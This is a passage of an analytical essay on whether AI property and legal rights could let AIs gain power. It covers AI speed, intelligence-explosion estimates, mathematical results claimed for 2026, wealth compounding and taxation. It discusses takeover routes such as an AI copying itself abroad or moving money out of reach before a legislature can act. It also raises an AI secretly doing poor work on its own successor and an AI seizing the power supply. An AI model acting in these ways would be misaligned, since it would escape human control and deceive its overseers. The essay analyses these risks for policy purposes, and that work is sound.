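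Coordination is also improving quickly. The September proof needed a special platform to keep the agents organised. In November, within the first ten minutes, the lead agent set up its own system for sharing out tasks, using an ordinary database. So it would be a mistake to rely on AIs staying as disorganised as they were in the Minecraft colony.

### Redesigning the work

People who expect fast AIs to gain power quickly can reasonably reply that Amdahl's law treats the slow steps as fixed, while a fast thinker could redesign the work to need fewer of them. Suppose the 20 slow days in the earlier project are ten experiments of two days each. If the AI studies each result so thoroughly that it needs only two experiments, the project takes just over four days, a speedup of about 25 times instead of five. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that in real laboratories,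 even where physical experiments set the pace, AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses and design a better next experiment.

A machine can sometimes take over the slow step entirely. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. It was far too long for anyone to check by hand, but a computer confirmed it the next day (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Some human checking can remain, even in mathematics. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five physicists took until 10 November to approve it (Mint, *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). A computer had already checked the logic, but they had to make sure that the statement it checked matched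 the problem physicists cared about.

Laboratories are harder to change. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a company building a "lights-out" lab in which robots handle samples around the clock. It also cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% in the wet lab, where people work with real chemicals and cells. Robots could prevent delays over nights and weekends, but they would not make the cells grow faster.

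The reply therefore holds when a step is slow because a person does it, or because people need many attempts to learn what a better-designed experiment would show in a few. It fails when the step requires observing effects over time, as in a five-year trial of a drug's long-term safety. It also fails when the delay exists to give somebody else a say. Defendants get time to respond, for example, and an AI can shorten that time only by persuading a legislature or a court. Building a factory falls in between, since robots might put up the walls faster but the neighbours can still object to the planning application.

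Law is one of the few areas where humans can decide how much of an advantage speed gives. If a court gave an AI's opponents the usual time to answer, the AI would lose most of the advantage of thinking fast, but it could still benefit from filing thousands of cases.

### Whether humans could withdraw a right in time

Speed also bears on the seventh premise, that humans couldn't take the rights back once they saw the harm. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. North Dakota's legislature, which passed one of the four state bans on AI personhood, normally meets only in odd-numbered years. If it granted AIs a right in the spring of 2027 and regretted it that summer, it would have to call a special session or wait until January 2029. An AI running at 100 times human speed could do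 about 150 years' worth of thinking during that wait.

However much thinking the AI could do, buying land, building data centres and winning over voters would still involve slow steps. The dangerous steps are the quick ones. An AI with a bank account could send its money abroad in seconds, and it could also copy itself. A two-terabyte model would take about half an hour to transfer over a fast commercial connection, at ten gigabits a second. Repealing the right would stop the AI from enforcing contracts in North Dakota but would not bring back the money or the copy.

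Courts can act sooner than legislatures. In an emergency, an American judge can freeze assets temporarily within a day or so, sometimes without hearing the other side. But somebody has to notice the harm and ask for the order, and by then the money may be gone. Banks can stop it sooner because their software already blocks suspicious payments. To restore a delay where speed is most dangerous, a law could require banks to hold any large transfer from an AI-owned account for a week.

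Legislators could also make a right expire every two years unless they renewed it. If they were slow to act, the AI would then lose the right instead of keeping it. An expiry date would not bring back copies that had already left the country, and it would be little use if AIs could vote on the renewal.

Speed matters much less if humans lose economic power gradually over decades. Even North Dakota's legislature would meet ten times in 20 years, easily often enough to repeal a statute. By then, the state's dependence on taxes from AI-owned firms would be a bigger obstacle than its infrequent sessions.

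## Testing whether very superhuman AI is possible

Speed and copying multiply whatever ability a system already has. The argument's sixth premise is the stronger claim that someone will build a very superhuman system, one that outperforms all human institutions combined. The takeover version relies most heavily on this premise.

The premise combines three questions: whether minds so far above ours are possible, whether AI research would ever produce one, and whether that would take a few years or a century. Legislators should probably care most about the timing, because a century would give them many chances to amend a law.

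### What a far superior mind would be like

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three forms a very superhuman mind might take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better, roughly as humans think better than chimpanzees.

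Speed and collective superintelligence require only more of the kind of thinking AIs already do, though slow steps and poor coordination limit what they can achieve. Quality superintelligence is harder to argue about because there are no known examples. But the human brain evolved under restrictions that don't apply to a data centre. It runs on about 20 watts, its signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. It would be a strange coincidence if the first species able to build computers were also the cleverest thing physics allows. Bostrom suspected we are closer to the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation.

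That is a good reason to think humans are not at the top of the scale, but it doesn't show how high the scale goes. A mind slightly better than von Neumann's would be superhuman, but not very superhuman.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks quality superintelligence is impossible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. He compares minds to computers. A very simple machine with enough memory can run any program a supercomputer can run, so beyond a low threshold computers differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks minds have a similar threshold and that humans have crossed it. On this view, an AI might think faster or remember more, but a patient human could eventually follow any of its ideas, and humans can use computers to add to their own speed and memory.

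The step from computing to explaining is open to doubt, because a person with a pencil could carry out every instruction in a program without understanding what the program does. Even if Deutsch is right, humans might understand a winning plan too late for it to help them in a contest for power. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, now has a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives its length as 17 million lines. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 24 years to finish.

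Deutsch's argument therefore counts only against the quality form, so a system could still be very superhuman through speed and numbers. His view also gives opponents of AI rights less support than they might expect, because he thinks any AI able to explain things as we do would be a person.

### Whether better AI would build still better AI

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect very superhuman AI. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next.

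The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a formal argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for systems of at least human level, "AI+" for systems above the best human, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained on the website of IEET, a technology ethics institute, that he refused to define any of the three terms. The published paper does define them, though the gap between a person and a mouse is not a precise measure.

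The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. Prinz (2012) describes the support for this step as a simple induction, in which intelligence of any given degree can be expected to lead to intelligence one degree higher. But the steps could shrink. If the first AI designed a successor 10 points better on some scale, and each later gain were half the one before, every generation would be better than the last, but the total gain would never reach 20 points.

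Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and he thought this assumption was the most promising target for critics. When 27 authors responded to his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on it. Economists have since tried to test the assumption with data.

### The arithmetic of an explosion

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

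growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ / *A*^β

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is the amount of research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.4, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

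While humans do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose AIs do all of it on a fixed set of computers. If they double the number of AI researchers those computers can run, the research effort doubles, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). It rises as the technology improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

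Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| | λ = 1, β = 0.8 | λ = 0.8, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| First ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold gain) | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| Next ten doublings | 1.4 years | 81 years |

With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, each doubling is so much faster than the last that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. No real technology could improve without limit, so something outside the equation would have to stop the doublings, perhaps the minimum amount of computing that a task needs. With the two values swapped, progress keeps slowing down, but it still reaches a 1,000-fold gain in 20 years, so AI could become far more capable than it is now without an explosion. People would also keep building more computers, which neither column includes.

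### What researchers have estimated

Nobody can measure λ and β separately, because the level of a technology has no natural unit. But researchers can estimate the ratio of the two from history by measuring how many times a technology's efficiency doubled for each doubling of the research effort behind it. An explosion requires a ratio above 1.

One of the best-known estimates is Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's, produced in 2025 for the research organisation Forethought. Davidson continued the work with Tom Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Tadepalli compares his result with both of these and with estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

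| Estimate | Field | Central ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

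Most of the ranges include values both above and below 1, so the same history is compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown. In Tadepalli's central case, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time research effort doubles, and a self-sustaining process needs it to become at least 2 times as efficient.

Tadepalli also thinks that the simple equation leaves out a second condition. In the equation, enough weak researchers are equal to one brilliant researcher. But he finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. So AIs must also learn to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks that still need humans will delay the rest. To estimate how fast that share is growing, he used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, on the length of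 task that a model can complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. His central estimate is a ratio of 3.45, which easily meets the condition.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and describe past AI development. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, far more than anything else.

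Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked at how much AI already helps AI researchers. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on a single scale. They estimated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Over roughly a year, leading Claude models gained 16 points, and by the end of it Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

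People tend to overrate how much a tool helps them, so the real figure was probably below 9%. But it averages over a period when the gains were growing, and models have improved since. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. Their calculation is good evidence that an explosion had not begun by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about 2027.

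### Chips, experiments and teamwork

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes expensive chips. A large group of AI researchers might therefore spend most of its time waiting for experiments, unless better thinking can make up for running fewer of them.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examined the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper over those years and researchers did not, so how each company changed its mix of chips and staff is a clue to how well one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more thinking can largely make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits progress even when there is more thinking.

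Their basic model gave 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible. They then tried a version in which research depends on how many experiments a company can afford at nearly the size of the largest current models, which get more expensive as those models grow. This version gave −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as research advances. In that case, human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

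The data don't show which of the two models is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They admit that both results could be wrong if that ratio changed much over time.

Even a moderate dependence on equipment can prevent an explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a weight of about 0.7 for thinking in its equation for research in general, with the rest going to physical work and equipment. If we apply these weights to the explosive column of the first table and keep the equipment fixed, extra thinking counts with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 1. This is less than the 0.8 for ideas getting harder to find, so each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

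Limits on how much research can be done in parallel may also slow AI progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools would raise the limit. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let thousands of engineers test ideas at once. If such tools improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, an explosion in AI research could be slower or might not happen.

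Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, and that the large one-off gain from replacing human teams with AI teams could come well before any limit. Nobody has measured the limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AIs the same research problem, for the same length of time, and seeing when extra members stop helping.

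All these limits assume a fixed stock of chips, but successful AI earns money that can buy more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this reinvestment in the calculation. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. But chips need buildings and power stations, which voters can object to. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

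### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that philosophers have not given good reasons to expect self-improving AI to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks they rely on unsupported growth assumptions. His reasons for doubt include physical limits and bottlenecks, the growing difficulty of finding good ideas, and the modest performance gains that huge increases in computing power have produced.

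Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that it now takes 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as it did in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort, and the number of transistors doubled about 20 times over the same period. The ratio of transistor doublings to effort doublings is nearly 5, well above the threshold of 1. If chips had been able to design chips, the same history would have pointed to an explosion. For the US economy as a whole, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply a ratio of only about a third. Whether the growing difficulty of finding ideas would prevent an explosion therefore depends on how much harder they get to find, and in which field.

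The complaint that improvements are modest depends on the scale used to measure them. On the Epoch index, each doubling of computing power has added roughly the same number of points over a very wide range. That could seem disappointing, but equal steps on scales like this often represent repeated multiplication. In chess ratings, a 100-point lead means the same odds of winning at any level, so each 100 points a player gains multiplies their odds against the same opponent. The same ambiguity weakens the claims Thorstad criticises, because "orders of magnitude more intelligent" means little without a unit. For judging AI rights, it would be more useful to know whether a system could run a central bank or outwit an army.

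He is right that Good should not have written "unquestionably". But most of the central estimates published since 2024 are slightly above 1, so someone can now think an explosion is about as likely as not without ignoring the growth data.

### Whether AIs would want better successors

Peter Salib, who with Goldstein defends economic rights for AIs, gives another reason to doubt that AIs would improve themselves in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024). Humans fear building an AI more capable than themselves because it might not share their goals, and an AI has the same reason to fear building its successor. If the software business from the earlier example cares only about its account balance, a more capable version might care about something else and spend the money on that.

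An AI that modified itself instead of building a new system would run the same risk. Peter Salib, writing on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, points out that a changed AI would want to keep its new goals, so it would not change itself back. On a Lawfare podcast, he said that self-improvement is less dangerous if AIs learn to recognize this risk before they can improve themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the opposite. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more intelligence. Both sides reason from what would be useful to the AI. Greater intelligence is useful, but so is a guarantee that nobody will change its goals, and an AI can't always have both. Some upgrades, such as renting faster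 processors, carry little risk because they leave the AI's goals unchanged. An AI with ambitious rivals might also accept a risk it disliked, as human developers say they do.

For now, developers decide whether to use AI to build its successors. AI companies already use their systems for AI research, and they don't need a system's consent to train its replacement. If Salib is right, an AI might openly refuse this work or secretly do it badly, and its owner might not notice the bad work.

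Rights would let an AI choose its clients and lawfully turn down work on its own successor. If enough AIs did so, an intelligence explosion would slow down. But AIs could also spend their earnings on the low-risk upgrades, so Salib's argument doesn't settle whether rights would speed up or slow down self-improvement.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is the field where AI now comes closest to outperforming an entire profession. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* traces the change over six months. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes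 and Lean* (2026) adds that OpenAI wrote out the results in full in Lean. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, and on 20 November Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Experts had not expected this. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

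The computer checks left no doubt that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one, and that several independently written programs accept every step.

It is less clear how far the achievement was superhuman, because a human helped direct it. Alpöge played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore, according to the mathematician Steven Strogatz in a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Strogatz compared them to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Claude seems to have taken the lead towards the end. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him admitting that he had not yet mastered the mathematics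 around the proof.

A human may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a 900-page draft proof that takes a completely different route. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. The draft is unfinished, but his former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, calls it credible and sees no major gaps. If the proof holds up, one very determined person was able to solve the problem, which would fit Deutsch's view that AIs exceed us in speed rather than in kind. The other 706 results would be just as striking, since no person or department has ever produced mathematics at that rate.

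Yudkowsky takes the proof as a serious warning. Understanding AI quotes him calling the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. But the newsletter says such ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that ability might be so uneven because AI improves fastest where a computer can easily check the answer. The AI can then make millions of attempts and learn from each one. Answers are easy to check in mathematics, games and much software. Two months before the Riemann proof, they wrote that a "narrow" acceleration could solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while messier fields made slow progress. Parts of AI research are also easy to check, such as making a model run faster, so the mathematical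 results make an explosion in AI research somewhat more likely. But a narrow explosion might produce systems that are brilliant at algorithms and ordinary at diplomacy. They add that it could also spread if such a system discovered a way for AI to learn new skills from very little experience.

Most activities that bring power can't be checked automatically, as a mathematical proof can. A general can't run a program to see whether a war plan works, and a company that buys a rival may not know for years whether it paid too much. Forecasts also take time to check, and the best teams of AIs are only about as good at forecasting as human professionals, even though AI is far better than those professionals at mathematics.

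Checking also works in mathematics because the goal is short and exact. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called unreadable. Nobody had to read them, because experts already agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says, and a machine could confirm that the code proved it. If an AI drafted a 250,000-page trade agreement, people couldn't check it this way, because no one has written down exactly what would make the agreement good for them.

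## Estimating how much wealth AIs could gather

The gradual version of the argument relies on the fifth premise, that AIs would keep and reinvest what they gain until they held enough to outweigh humans. With property rights, an AI could invest its earnings and reinvest the returns for as long as it runs, so it could get rich without outperforming governments.

### How small differences compound

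Suppose AIs start with 0.1% of the world's wealth. If their holdings grow by 15% a year and human holdings by 5%, AIs will own half of all wealth after about 76 years. If AI holdings grow by 50% a year instead, it will take about 19 years.

At the start, humans own 999 times as much as AIs, and each year that ratio falls by a factor of 1.15/1.05, or about 1.095. More generally, if AIs start with a share *s* of all wealth, and AI and human holdings grow at rates *a* and *h*, the number of years until AIs own half is

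ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / ln((1 + *a*)/(1 + *h*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. With human holdings growing by 5% a year throughout, this gives:

| AIs' starting share | AI growth per year | Years until AIs own half | Years until AIs own 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 366 | 482 |
| 0.1% | 15% | 76 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 19 | 26 |
| 1% | 15% | 51 | 75 |
| 0.01% | 15% | 101 | 125 |

The starting share matters less than the gap between the growth rates. Starting with ten times as much money shortens the time AIs need by only about 25 years, but if the gap shrinks to two percentage points, they need more than 350 years.

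AIs' wealth could grow ten percentage points a year faster than humans' if AIs spent less, even if they invested no better. Suppose both earn 15% a year on what they own. Humans spend two-thirds of that on housing, food and holidays, so their holdings grow by 5%. If AIs spend nothing, their holdings grow by the full 15%. Real AIs would presumably spend something on their goals, which would narrow the gap.

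The figures also assume that total wealth will grow very fast. When AIs own half of it, with their half growing by 15% a year and the human half by 5%, total wealth is growing by 10% a year, about three times as fast as the world economy grows now. If such growth is doubtful, so is the 76-year estimate. If it does happen, humans will be about 40 times richer when they lose their majority of the wealth than they were at the start.

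### What AIs could earn

World wealth is very roughly $500 trillion, so 0.1% of it is about $500 billion. The obvious way for AIs to get that much would be to work for it.

Suppose a human developer charges $50 an hour, and a copy of the software business from the earlier example costs $1 an hour to run. If the copy charges $5, it gets the client and saves $4 for every hour it works. About 14 million copies working around the clock at that rate would save $500 billion in a year.

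An AI that costs $1 to run probably couldn't keep charging much more than that for its work. Anyone else who can run a similar system for $1 can undercut it, and competition will push the price down to around $1, leaving the AIs nothing to save. Much of that $1 is rent for computer chips, so if chips are scarce, the gains from AI work go to the chips' owners, who are currently humans. Critics of the idea that AIs could peacefully earn their way to great wealth therefore expect AI wages to settle at subsistence, which for an AI means its running costs.

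Supporters of AI rights reply that wages might take a while to fall to running costs. The first independent AIs would enter a labour market in which workers are scarce and well paid, and they could save until there were enough AIs to bring wages down. If the law made new AIs expensive to create, wages might stay above running costs indefinitely. A legal cap on the number of AIs would help prevent them from outnumbering humans, but it would also protect the wages of existing AIs by limiting competition.

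A right to refuse copying, which looks like one of the basic negative rights, would have a similar effect. If the software business could stop other people from running its weights, it would compete only with different models, and for a while it would be like a firm with a patent.

Wages could plausibly give AIs some starting capital, but they are a poor explanation for decades of growth at 15%. Sustaining that growth would require AIs to own assets that earn money.

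### Who ends up with the capital

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask who would own the capital in a fully automated economy. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Capital needed workers to use it, so as the rich accumulated more, each unit of capital earned less and workers earned more. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. But once machines can do every job, they argue, extra capital no longer needs extra workers, and this limit on inequality disappears.

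Nearly all wealth then goes to those who were richest when the change came, or to their heirs, and among these to the ones who save most and invest for long-run growth. AIs would be at a disadvantage because they would start with almost nothing. But they are very well suited to saving and investing for the long run, since an AI needs no pension and has no heirs to squander its fortune. Trammell and Patel also mention that AIs may find it much easier than people to commit themselves to a policy.

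The best way to invest for long-run growth is roughly the Kelly rule, which is to risk the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of one's wealth. The earlier bettor who staked 10% of her money on each 55% chance was following it. If she had staked 25% on the same bets, she would typically have lost more than 99% of her money instead of multiplying it. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything eventually.

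People without capital can still catch up by founding companies. A large part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand quickly while they are still privately owned by their founders, early employees and a few large investors. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working once "the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". They assume that AIs have owners. With private law rights, an AI that founded a company could keep the founder's shares. I suspect the right to hold shares would add more to AI wealth than the right to a wage.

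Very few people own much of the wealth counted here as human. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public shares held by American households, the poorer half own 1%, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For US incomes it is now 0.42, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think full automation could push it to about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Most people would then have lost their economic power to other people long before AIs owned half of all wealth.

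One commenter on the essay, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, instead expects the human share to fall to roughly zero. The commenter argues that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, and that AIs will know before humans do which kinds are worth owning. This is possible, but only if AIs invest for themselves. If they invest for human clients, the clients benefit from what the AIs know.

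Others question the argument's structure. The blogger thezvi complains in *Dos Capital* that people in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) writes that he kept losing track of the parts, which include how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Wear matters a good deal for AIs. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30% of their value each year. An AI that kept its wealth in chips would have to earn about 45% of their value each year, after paying for electricity, for its wealth to grow by 15%.

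### What taxes could do

In the 15% example, an annual tax of about 8.7% on everything AIs own would cut their growth to the human rate and keep their share of wealth constant. Present taxes are far lower. Companies pay tax on profits, but they can deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the normal return on an investment (Korinek and Lockwood 2026, *Public finance in the age of AI*). An AI-owned company that put all its profits into new chips might pay very little. It would also mostly avoid sales taxes, because it wouldn't buy consumer goods such as groceries.

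Korinek and Lockwood work out how much a government should tax in an extreme case where a single AI entity owns all the capital in the economy, spends some of the output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. Humans own nothing and live on the tax. The economists compare this to harvesting, since taking too much now leaves less to grow, while taking too little keeps people poor today for the sake of later years. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4% a year. This rate doesn't depend on the AI's productivity or goals.

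A 4% annual tax on $500 trillion of capital would raise $20 trillion, or about $2,400 for each person alive. That is a poor living in most countries. But if the capital grew by 15% a year before tax, the payment would double about every seven years, and people could become very comfortable without owning anything.

Humans would not be in charge, however, because the tax in this model is meant to support human consumption and doesn't limit what AIs own. In the earlier example, a 4% tax would only delay AIs owning half of the wealth from 76 years to about 138. Korinek and Lockwood also consider people who care more about keeping their consumption steady over time. In that case, the best tax rate rises with the growth rate of AI capital. It is about 11% when that capital grows by 20% a year. For growth of 15%, the same formula gives about 8.6%, which happens to be almost exactly the rate that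 would keep the AIs' share constant.

A government also has to collect the tax. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries. When one country raises its tax rate, she puts all new money into the other. If her return is 5% a year, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after around a decade, but if it is 100%, this takes only a year. They conclude that taxing capital would need international agreement, which they expect to get harder, because a tax haven that attracted enough machines could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. An AI could also move along with its money, whereas a human investor has to live somewhere, usually among people who vote.

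### Why a better worker might still hire a worse one

Humans would keep a larger share of wealth if AIs kept paying them for work. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could last long after AIs do every job better, because humans would still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that they would give up less by doing those tasks than AIs would.

In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills clients $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. But Alice could earn $500 from clients in that half hour, so she is $200 better off if she hires Betty, even though Betty is slower.

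Alice hires Betty because she is short of time. An AI can copy itself, so it wouldn't be short of time in the same way, and the argument works only if it is short of something else. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. It is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own servers. But a chip can't look for primes while it is steering a repair robot. If an hour on that chip is worth $200 to the AI, and a repair takes the robot an hour, the AI will gladly pay a human technician $100 to do it. It could also offer the technician something it can easily produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

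More chips would help the AI find more primes however clever it becomes, so this trade could go on for a very long time. Salib and Goldstein call the example a toy model and do not say that the trade must continue. The example depends on the AI being short of something that human workers don't use.

Humans may also remain better at some things. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to catch up at most physical work, but think people could keep an odd assortment of jobs for longer than many expect, such as those that need a finer sense of touch than robots have. A few such jobs might support a lot of people. In the twentieth century, farming and manufacturing became so productive that they shrank as a share of the economy, while work whose productivity grew more slowly took up more of it. Trammell and Patel agree that if some important tasks still needed people, demand for those people would be enormous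 and labour's share of income could even rise, but they don't think such tasks will last.

### Chips, energy and land

People need energy to live, but not AI chips. If AIs are short of energy, a human worker uses up the resource that the AI wants to save.

A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Crops turn roughly 1% of the sunlight that falls on them into food, so one person needs about 240 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a day. Solar panels on the same land, at 20% efficiency, would produce 48 kilowatt-hours of electricity, enough to run a six-kilowatt machine for an eight-hour shift. If a machine can do a technician's job on less than that, an AI short of energy would prefer to use the land for solar panels than to grow food for a technician.

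Salib and Goldstein accept this and write that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. An AI that kept to the law could cause some of the same harm by outbidding farmers for land, which is also how Kulveit and colleagues think food could become unaffordable.

It is hard to say whether chips or energy would run short first. Chips are difficult to make, which helps humans for now. But AIs would have strong reasons to get better at making them, while nobody can increase the supply of land or sunlight. Over a long enough period, the main shortage seems likely to shift from chips to energy.

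Even a shortage of chips sets no lower limit on human wages. Suppose an AI can do an hour of human bookkeeping with ten cents' worth of chip time. Nobody will pay a human bookkeeper more than ten cents an hour, so she will earn at most 80 cents for an eight-hour day. She and her client both still gain from the trade, consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, but she can't live on what she earns.

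Something like this happened to horses. They could still pull carts, but their work was often worth less than it cost to feed them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

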